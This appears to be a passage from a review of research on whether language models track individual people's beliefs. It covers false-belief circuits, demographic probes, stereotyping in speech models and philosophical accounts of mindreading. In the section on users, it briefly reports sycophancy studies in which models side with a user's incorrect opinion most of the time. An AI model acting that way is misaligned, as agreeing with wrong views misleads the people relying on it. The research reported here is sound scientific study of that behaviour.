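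Models use the value slot for both asserted and derived beliefs. In models without instruction training, directions found with one kind of belief kept 74% to 97% of their effect when used to control the other. This is relevant to users because they sometimes state what they believe and sometimes only reveal what they have seen.

### The same machinery handles photographs and code

People seem to have brain regions that specialize in thinking about minds. One region responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, although both involve something that no longer matches the world. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used the same comparison to look for a specialized mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B. They wrote three kinds of prompt:

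- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program copies a list, then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In the control versions, Alice sees the move, the photographer takes the picture afterward, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change to the list appears under both names.

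The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a matched prompt. In Qwen, the heads that detected whether the belief, photograph or copy had diverged from the current state of the world were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. When both the divergence and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads.

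The divergence signal also seems to control where the retrieval heads attend. When the researchers subtracted it just before those heads, attention shifted from the truck's old location to its current one.

To test whether the three tasks share this signal, the team estimated a divergence direction from each task and steered the same 22 heads with it. The table shows the effect on the model's answers, relative to the direction from the task's own prompts:

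| Prompts tested | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The direction derived from photographs changed answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the direction derived from beliefs did. This is strong evidence that the tasks share mechanisms, though the weaker transfer to photographs and code suggests that each task also uses some of its own.

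In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found similar sharing in models with about 3 billion parameters. Directions that select a belief also help select what is true in a movie, in the past or in a hypothetical situation.

Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional circuits used only for beliefs. Their patches changed activations only at the end of the prompt, and the inference that Alice missed the move may already have occurred by then. That inference is a likely place for belief-specific computation because it requires a link between seeing and knowing, whereas working out what a photograph shows requires only the order of events.

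The stories also contain only one outdated belief, so a signal that means "use the old location" is enough to answer the question. If Alice and Bob held different outdated beliefs, the model would also need to identify whose belief to retrieve. Sahin and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### How the ability develops

Prakash and colleagues chose models that already did well on their stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined how common the ability is by testing 41 open models on 192 versions of the false-belief task. Half of these were controls in which the character sees the move. Each passage ends with an incomplete sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations.

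Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher, while instruction training and the amount of training text had no significant independent effect.

Trott and colleagues also used the models to test how much of human performance the statistics of language could explain. For every model, adding whether John saw the move predicted people's answers much better than the model's probabilities alone, so exposure to language could not fully explain people's sensitivity to what John knows. It could explain their response to the wording, because both people and models chose the old location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of this effect in people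 was within the range of the models.

This conclusion applies only to the models tested, which had at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high accuracy on outdated beliefs in the household task suggests that language models can score higher than these did, although newer models also receive training beyond predicting text.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, and the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved only late in pretraining. So the ability seems to require both a large enough model and far more text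 than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Part of the late improvement came from a shortcut. On false-belief passages, the two larger models beat chance only when the last sentence used "thinks". As OLMo 2 13B learned to handle those passages, its accuracy suddenly fell on passages that used "thinks" about someone who had seen the move. It had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign that the person was mistaken. Later fine-tuning improved its answers on false-belief passages without "thinks" but did not remove this bias.

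OLMo 2 13B also mixed up the characters. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is because she moved it. But when the model had to complete a sentence about where the character who moved the item "thinks" it is, it tended to favor the old location. This tendency was stronger when the other character had a false belief, so one character's mistake affected the answer about the other. The model could usually identify who had moved the item, so it had not simply lost track of the events.

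### Why binding a belief to a person is not a category prior

Unlike a category prior, the lookup that Prakash and colleagues describe doesn't depend on Carla's social group. The label "second character" contains no information about her age, gender or nationality. Changing her drink in the story from coffee to tea changes the answer, even though her group stays the same. The model can also bind different drinks to two women of the same age and background.

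A model can track individuals with the same machinery it uses for photographs and code, but its lookup has to include the right person. Prakash and colleagues provide better evidence of this than Sahin and colleagues do, because their lookup uses the character's own label, while a divergence signal only has to distinguish old information from current information. OLMo 2's confusion of the two characters is a failure to keep individuals apart, but it isn't stereotyping, since the wrong belief came from another person in the story and not from a group.

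A language model that links one belief to a user has much less than an individualized model of that user. If it knows only that Carla thinks the cup contains coffee, it can't predict anything else about her. Assumptions about a group could also influence which beliefs the model stores. For example, a model that assumes older users have outdated information could record that a 70-year-old believes the old train time, as though she had stated it.

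None of these experiments tested whether a character's social group affects the belief the model assigns to them. A tester could describe the same character as 25 or 75 years old and vary whether the story says what she saw. Her age should make no difference if the story includes this information, but if it doesn't, any effect of her age must come from the model's prior assumptions about age.

### From story characters to the user

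Nobody seems to have tested whether these circuits track the user's beliefs. Research on how models process users' opinions internally has mostly studied whether the model agrees with them. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes and steering to locate and change sycophantic behavior.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, came closest to comparing users with other people. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's incorrect opinion, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The models chose the incorrect answer less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else. In layer 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for "I believe" and "they believe" pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.04 for opinions from experts.

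This suggests that the model processes the two differently, but layer 32 is the model's last layer, where activations largely reflect the answer it is about to give. The answers differed, so the activations would probably differ even if the model had looked up both beliefs in the same way. Wang and colleagues also never asked the models what the user believed.

The circuits could plausibly work for users too, because a model processes a conversation as one text, the user is another participant to whom it can bind a belief, and the value slot already handles stated beliefs. But a story introduces its characters in order and says what each of them saw, whereas a user may reveal a belief in passing, thousands of words before it matters, and rarely describes everything they have seen. The KaBLE results show that some models can report Mary's false belief but not the user's, so the process must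 differ somewhere.

Suppose a model correctly reports that Mary thinks the train leaves at 9:40, but denies that the user thinks so, even though the user has said it does. The model may have failed to bind 9:40 to the user, or it may have bound the time correctly and then selected the real departure time. To find out which, a tester can locate the belief router with prompts about Mary and copy its activations from those prompts into the prompt about the user. If the answer changes to 9:40, the model had the user's belief available but did not select it. The prompt about the user should also mention a friend who expects the train at 9:25, to check that the model retrieves the user's belief and not any time that conflicts with the timetable.

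A second experiment could put the user in Carla's place by using the sentence "Bob filled the bottle with beer, then I filled the cup with coffee." When Prakash and colleagues swapped the characters' and objects' labels but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, the model answered with the other drink. If the same swap works with "I", the model binds beliefs to its user the same way it does to a character. The tester could then add increasing amounts of conversation between the user's statement and the question to find out how long the binding lasts.

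## Checking that encoded identity affects the answer

The information a probe finds about a person may be left over from earlier processing and never affect the answer, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. The probe uses Gemma 2 9B's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The researchers split these activations into thousands of separate features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's own "true" or "false" answer. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly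 only for the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features had some effect too.

### Readable, faithfully arranged and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used*, by Fathin Robbani, applies this distinction to demographic groups and adds a third property:

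- **Readable:** a probe can recover a group's opinions from the activations.
- **Faithfully arranged:** groups with similar opinions have similar activations, and groups that disagree have different ones.
- **Used:** changing the encoded identity changes the answer.

Testing the second property requires representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*, the researcher calculates the distance between every pair of items in each of two systems, then correlates the two lists of distances. The method can compare things as different as activations and survey answers because the researcher doesn't have to work out which activation corresponds to which answer.

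In Robbani's study, the survey distance between two groups is how far one group's answers would have to move along the scale to match the other's. If 20% of respondents would have to move two steps, the distance is 0.4. The internal distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two groups' activations. Here is an invented example with three groups and two models:

| Pair | Survey | Model A | Model B |
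|---|---|---|---|
| Younger and older Democrats | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Younger Democrats and older Republicans | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Model A's distances are in the same order as the survey's, so the rank correlation is 1. A probe could also distinguish the three groups in Model B, but that model places the two Democratic groups farthest apart, and its correlation is −0.5. With three pairs, a random order would match the survey's one time in six, so a real test needs many more groups.

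### Mistral's map of American opinion

Robbani used 169 subgroups from the Pew panel that Rennard and Xypolopoulos also used. Each subgroup combined two attributes, for example Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The subgroups covered six kinds of combination, with 153 to 528 pairs of subgroups in each. Robbani described every subgroup to Mistral 7B in four wordings and recorded the activations at 1,089 places in the model, including each of its 1,024 attention heads.

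The internal distances correlated with the survey distances at up to 0.63. Picking the best of 1,024 heads can produce a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 from noise alone, but Robbani accounted for this by choosing the head on some of the data and calculating the 0.63 on the rest.

The labels themselves could also produce a match, since "high school graduate" and "some college" are similar phrases for groups with similar opinions. Similarity of wording alone gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani controlled for it, the match at one head was still 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six combinations, the exception being race and religion. Qwen3 8B showed a similar pattern, so the map isn't specific to one model.

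### How little the answers depend on the map

Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's predicted answers moved to the new group's real ones. The average movement was less than 2% of the model's total prediction error. With a different set of questions and a slightly different calculation, it was 3.2%, and 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

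Expressing the effect as a percentage of the total error understates it, because much of that error is the same for every group. But the effect is still tiny compared with real differences of opinion. For subgroups defined by age and party, swapping the identity moved the answers by about 0.01 steps on the scale, while the real subgroups differed by at least 0.13 on average.

To find where in the model identity affects the answer, Robbani copied activations from one subgroup's prompt into another's, at the token that states the identity. The last column below gives the p-value for whether patching all the heads in layer 11 moved the answers toward the other group's real ones. With 12 tests, only a value below about 0.004 is convincing.

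| Attributes | Match with survey | Movement after identity swap, as share of error | p-value for patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

The effect is clearest for race and ideology, the combination with the second-worst map, so a good map doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The results are weaker evidence that the well-mapped attributes have no influence, because Robbani tested only 12 pairs of subgroups per combination, and a patch in one layer can fail if other layers carry the same information.

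The map may also have weakened by the time the model answers. Robbani scored it on prompts that only described a respondent. When the prompt also included a survey question, the match fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, though it rose for race and religion. Robbani argues that this doesn't explain the mismatch, because the weakened map predicts the effects of patching no better than the original. But six combinations are too few to settle that, and there is no reason to expect a map that has almost vanished to affect the answer.

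The head from which an identity is easiest to read can be a poor place to change it. For race and religion, patching only the head with the best overall map moved the answers away from the target group's real answers. In all 12 pairs, it moved them further away than patching a random head did.

### When a probe predicts better than the model answers

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, found that probes on a model's activations matched the real answers of 22 demographic groups 52% to 66% better than the model's own answers did. The information appeared in the middle layers, and they traced its loss to the final conversion into token probabilities. This kind of gap also occurs outside demographics. *Inside-Out* proposes a test for it using factual questions and calls it "hidden knowledge".

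Robbani's probe also beat the model's answers, but little of its advantage came from distinguishing between groups. For subgroups by age and party, the model's answers were 0.300 steps from the real ones on average, and the probe's predictions were 0.211 steps away. Predicting each subgroup's answer from the average of all the other subgroups' real answers to the same question, with no information about the subgroup itself, reduced the error to 0.133. When Robbani ranked the subgroups within each question, the probe's ranking had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the real one, and the ranking from the model's own answers did no worse.

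The probe had an advantage because its training data included other subgroups' real answers to the same questions. It could improve on the model by learning how Americans in general answer each question, without telling the groups apart. Jahanparast and colleagues compared the predictions for each group with that group's own answers, so some of the improvement they found could have come from learning these general patterns.

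They also found attention-head features that respond to particular groups, and changing those features made the model's answers more or less like those groups' answers. So encoded identity can affect answers, but this doesn't show how much it does at its normal strength. For Mistral, the identity swap suggests that the effect is very small.

The best evidence that a model uses such an arrangement comes from politics. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Words whose activations lay toward "liberal" also lay toward "good" under the liberal instruction and toward "bad" under the conservative one. The researchers then steered the model along one contrast, such as soft and hard, while it rated words on another, such as good and bad. The resulting changes in the ratings correlated more strongly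 with the arrangement of the persona the model was playing. For the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.59 with the liberal arrangement and 0.44 with the conservative one. For the conservative persona, it was 0.74 with the conservative arrangement and 0.57 with the liberal one.

An instruction to play a partisan is a much stronger cue than a line about a survey respondent, which may explain part of the contrast with Robbani's results. Robbani also found a clear effect for only one combination of attributes, a pair that included ideology, so models may rely on ideology more than on other attributes.

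### Speech models that recognize a speaker and don't adapt

The experiments on opinions concern hypothetical respondents or personas. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested whether eight speech models use what they can hear about their own user. In one task, a synthetic voice asks for a product or for health advice, and the model chooses between two answers, such as a men's watch and a women's watch. The prompt explicitly tells the model to tailor its choice to the speaker's voice. The table averages the results for male and female voices, so a model that ignored the voice would score about 50% in the third column:

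| Model | Identifies gender when asked | Chooses the matching answer | Chooses it when the prompt states the gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | 97% | 73% | 98% |
| MOSS-Audio | 99% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 93% | 61% | 99% |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 95% | 53% | 98% |

These models could recognize the speaker's gender and could choose the right product for a man or a woman, but they often failed to use the speaker's gender when choosing. They mostly chose the women's version whoever was speaking, and they had a similar preference when they received only a transcript.

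Stating the label in text also made the models stereotype more. In another task, the models continued a conversation with either a stereotypical or a counterstereotypical reply, without being asked to consider the speaker's age. Qwen3-Omni identified 88% of elderly voices correctly, but chose the stereotypical reply for elderly speakers only 53% of the time. When the prompt stated the speaker's age, that rose to 85%. Voxtral recognized only 13% of elderly voices, and its rate of stereotypical replies rose from 49% to 76% when the prompt stated the age. A model can therefore seem fair either because it doesn't recognize the group or because it recognizes the group but doesn't act on it. Either kind of model could start stereotyping once a user mentions their age.

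### What follows for claims about user models

A probe can show that a model represents groups accurately, but not that this representation affects how the model treats anyone. Even if it did, the model would only be applying an accurate prior about the user's group.

A poor simulation doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, either. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's models, for example, may have encoded the attributes they didn't use. Better prompts or training might bring out such information but could also bring out stereotypes, as the speech models show.

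The evidence is limited because Robbani ran the patching experiments on a single model with 7 billion parameters, and the newest commercial models may connect identity to answers much better. The real answers are also averages for groups of Americans. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's activations faithfully arrange information about one particular person and whether the model then uses it.

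### A sequence for testing a given model

A tester with access to a model's activations can take the properties in order:

1. **Decode.** Train the probe on prompts that include the question the model has to answer, since the map may fade when a question appears. Kozlowski and colleagues found that a truth probe trained without a persona rated the same controversial claims as true under one political persona and false under the other, so the tester also needs to check the probe under each persona. The comparison with a text-only classifier still applies. Garg's did about as well with only the user's messages as with the whole conversation.
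2. **Compare with the world.** Check whether groups that answer differently in surveys also have different activations. Choose the layer or head on half of the groups and score it on the other half. Include a prediction that ignores the group, and check whether the probe gets the order of the groups right on individual questions.
3. **Intervene.** Replace the identity in the prompt first, because this shows roughly how much movement to expect. Then patch the activations and check that the answer moves toward the new group's real answers, since a change in some other direction is not a success. Removing a direction, as Yan and colleagues did, or steering toward a stated identity, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández did, tests the same link.
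4. **Measure the output.** Robbani read the probabilities of the answer letters, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model answers as if in an interview and a second model sorts the replies into the survey's categories. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this method adds errors of its own. A result is most convincing if both methods give it.

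To test for information about individuals, the tester can repeat the sequence with real people who share the same demographics, using the public data behind Peng and colleagues' mega-study. Each person's prompt would contain some of their earlier answers, and the tester would check whether people whose prompts produce closer activations also gave closer answers to new questions. Because their listed demographics are identical, those labels could not produce a match. Patching activations from one person's prompt into the model's run on another's would then show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

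## What the evidence implies for claims of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge, to oneself and to others. *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, traces the idea to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists also call it mindreading. When people say that a language model has a theory of mind about its user, they may mean any of four claims:

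| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What else could explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes the user's traits | Linear probes, compared with a text-only classifier | The wording of the conversation |
| It infers those traits from cues | Different cues for the same trait, with the topic fixed | Topical association |
| It holds a belief state for this person, distinct from its own information | False beliefs in matched users, with separate questions about the facts | Copying or agreeing with the user |
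| It uses that state to predict and act | Tasks where the best reply depends on the false belief; patching the belief | A reply that suits everyone |

The claims are ordered from easiest to hardest to establish, but a later claim could be true of a model even if an earlier one is false. For example, Llama 3 70B's lookup of what Carla believes doesn't depend on her social group. Stronger evidence that a model encodes demographics is therefore not evidence that it tracks beliefs.

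### The argument from association

A skeptic can put the case against mindreading in four steps:

1. What researchers decode about users from a model's activations is demographic.
2. The decoded demographics are associations between words and groups.
3. Associating words with groups does not attribute a mental state to anyone.
4. So language models do not read their users' minds.

Step 1 describes the dashboard study and most later studies that probe models for information about users, but Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded travelers' preferences, which are closer to desires than to demographics. They also changed the recommended flight by inserting a different preference.

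Step 2 fits the dashboard study, where a text-only classifier did about as well as the probes. It fits the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks less well, because the models apparently inferred race from a candidate's college and used that inference. But the inference is about a category, so it supports only the first two claims.

Step 3 is correct about demographics, since classifying someone as a retiree does not establish what they believe. It fails if the skeptic extends it to everything a model learns from the statistics of language. In the false-belief experiment by Trott and colleagues, one of the best performers was a version of OLMo 2 13B trained only to predict text. Every passage mentioned each location twice, so the model could not find the answer by counting mentions. Although the model used a shortcut involving the word "thinks", its answers also depended on what the character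 had seen.

Step 4 therefore claims too much. Demographic probes provide no evidence of mindreading, but that is not evidence that models lack it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer mindreading from success on a belief test, since a language model can pass because of some accidental pattern in the wording. *ToMBench* draws a parallel with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

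### Stereotypes in human mindreading

The skeptic's argument treats stereotyping and mindreading as alternatives. Three philosophers have studied how the two are related in people, and they disagree.

Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that people mostly predict one another's behavior without attributing beliefs, relying instead on the situation, what they would do themselves, stereotypes, personality traits and past behavior. In *Reading people or reading minds*, Andrews uses two Sherlock Holmes stories to distinguish mindreading from person reading. Holmes uses mindreading to find a hidden photograph when he reasons that Irene Adler wants to keep it and knows where it is, so she will run to it if the house seems to be on fire. He uses person reading when a respectable man disappears after being seen at an opium den, and Holmes reasons that he is not the sort of man who takes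 opium.

On Andrews's view, people attribute beliefs mainly to explain puzzling behavior. A child can pass a false-belief task by using the rule that people look for things where they left them. Andrews's account therefore offers less support for mindreading in language models than it may seem to. A model that predicts from stereotypes would be using a method that people also use, but that method is not mindreading. Andrews also holds that understanding people requires building models of individuals, which can include their moods and experiences as well as their groups, whereas stereotype lookup uses only the groups.

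Westra, in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy*, objects that stereotypes change which mental states people attribute. In one experiment, sixth-graders judged ambiguous acts, such as taking a pencil without asking, as meaner and more threatening when the student was Black. Westra argues that if stereotyping bypassed mental states, it should not affect how people interpret intentions. Westra admits that a direct association between race and wrongdoing could explain the results of a similar study, but considers this implausible.

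In Westra's account, people use stereotypes to infer character traits, use those traits to infer likely beliefs and desires, and then predict what someone will do. For example, someone who considers Claire honest expects her to want to return a wallet she finds. If the account is right, people would also attribute more false beliefs to groups they stereotype as incompetent. This fits evidence that mock jurors consider elderly witnesses' memories less accurate.

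A stereotype could serve as a prior about beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks that 60% of older travelers and 30% of younger ones still expect the old train time. One traveler of each age then mentions yesterday's alert. People who know the new time are 20 times as likely to mention it as people who don't, so the estimates should fall to 7% for the older traveler and 2% for the younger one. An observer who stayed at 60% for the older traveler would be doing stereotype lookup, even though the estimate is about a belief.

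Some of the evidence Andrews reviews doesn't fit the order of Westra's steps. People judge faster whether a behavior fits a stereotype than whether it fits a trait, which would be odd if stereotypes worked only through traits. Children also don't start predicting behavior from traits until middle childhood, years after they pass false-belief tasks. Westra can accept the second point, because in Westra's account stereotypes supplement a basic ability to track mental states. But a language model that only applied stereotypes would lack that basic ability.

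Spaulding's Model Theory, developed in the book *How We Understand Others* (2018), counts applying either a rough or a detailed psychological profile to someone as mindreading. According to the theory, people use a detailed profile when accuracy matters to them. When speed matters more, they use a rough one, which they base on themselves for someone in their own group and on a stereotype for an outsider.

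Simulation theorists, who hold that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, could object that Spaulding's profiles are instructions for what to imagine. Spaulding replies that stereotypes about someone else's group play no part in one's own decisions, so they fit better in a theory based on information about other people. A broader problem is that almost any way of predicting people counts as mindreading on this account, so it tells us little that a language model meets the standard. The predicted shift from sketch to portrait is more useful because a tester can look for it, as with Fiske and Neuberg's continuum.

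These accounts show that a system can use stereotypes and still understand people, but none implies that stereotyping alone is enough. For Westra, a stereotype contributes to mindreading by changing the mental states a perceiver attributes to someone, which the perceiver then uses to predict behavior. To test whether a model does this, a tester could describe a student who takes a classmate's pencil, vary the student's race, and ask what the student intended and will do next. The tester would then ask for the prediction again with the intention stated outright. If race affected the prediction only through the attributed intention, its effect should disappear. If the effect remains, the model also links the group directly to the behavior.

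### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

*regret = points the best response would have earned − points the model earned*

In the simplest experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play had an average regret of 1 per round.

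| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 and Mixtral predicted their partner well but played badly. Even when the prompt revealed the partner's next move, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly.

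Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they test only prediction. These results show that a language model can predict a partner's behavior without using that prediction when deciding what to do. We can usually assume that a person who made the same prediction would use it.

Playing all three moves equally often makes little sense against a partner who never changes, though the models can be defended on the grounds that it is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept that some applications need only predictions, because a person makes the decision, but they point out that a recommended action would usually still be useful.

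The models are also old, and the DeepSeek result suggests that training in reasoning can solve the simplest case. However, DeepSeek's regret rose to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors when its partner responded to its moves. The gap also persists in newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Yin and colleagues' scheduling task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

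When a model chooses the wrong action, the error doesn't show whether it inferred the wrong beliefs or failed to use the right ones. Lombardi and Lenci had GPT-4o-mini choose how a character would respond to requests such as "Can you open the window?", varying which characters knew that the handle was broken. The model often chose actions that did not fit what the characters knew. They suggest that earlier successes came from shallow statistical associations, but a failure to use correctly inferred beliefs could produce the same mistakes.

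Success in this game can also be misleading. The simple learning program predicted and played well by learning from past moves, with no concept of belief. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem a system solves, not by how it solves it. However, the fourth claim requires the model to act on a belief state, so low regret in this game can't establish it.

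A task can test for theory of mind only if the best response depends on what the other person believes. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring how much a player loses by using the best response to one partner against another. In rock-paper-scissors, a move chosen for one partner is equally likely to win, tie or lose against a randomly chosen partner, so the player averages 1 point per round less than with the best response. Yin and colleagues' scheduling task would score low on this measure, since the best schedule rarely depended on what people believed. A tester should calculate this loss before treating a model's helpful replies to different users as evidence of theory of mind.

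### General-purpose machinery

Models answer questions about outdated beliefs partly by using a signal that they also use for outdated photographs and copied lists. This counts against claims that the models have theory of mind if the term means a mechanism specialized for minds, but not if it means an ability. Westra's account of theory of mind in people also relies on a general mechanism, a layered form of prediction that some theorists also use to explain how people recognize a cup from its edges and surfaces.

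The more serious concern is that a general rule may give the right answer only when it happens to match the person's belief. Suppose a model assumes that people go by the first timetable they saw. It will be right about a traveler who saw only the old poster but wrong about one who later read an alert, so a test should include both. Tests of children need the same control, because children could pass the usual task with Andrews's rule about where people left things.

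### Whether attributing beliefs improves predictions

Interpretationists in philosophy hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret werewolf among them.

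For each case, a model answered 16 prompts about the same uncertain fact. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about each case by a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For decisions, the formula was:

*log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z*

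The constants *a* and *b* are specific to each prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable, and often made different choices when the researchers reworded the same decision as a bet.

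Requiring perfect consistency would be too strict, because people's choices also change with wording. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow each answer to reflect the belief with some noise. They acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The experiment concerns what models believe about the world, not what they think users believe. The Werewolf task comes closest to modeling a user, because it requires judging a particular player's hidden role. In two models that reasoned before answering, about half the variation in probability estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning text the model had written. A belief can therefore depend partly on the conversation and not just on the model, as a belief about a particular user would have to.

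A tester could use the same method to find out whether a model attributes a belief to its user. The tester would ask the model questions whose answers all depend on whether the user still expects the 9:40 train, such as when the user will leave home, whether they need a warning and what would surprise them. A single number for each user, estimated from half the answers, should predict the other half better than the user's social group and the real timetable do. Otherwise, a stereotype or the facts would explain the answers just as well.

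An interpretationist could say that a model that passes this test attributes the belief to the user. Someone who thinks attribution requires a particular internal state would also want to find that state and see all the answers change together when a researcher patches it.
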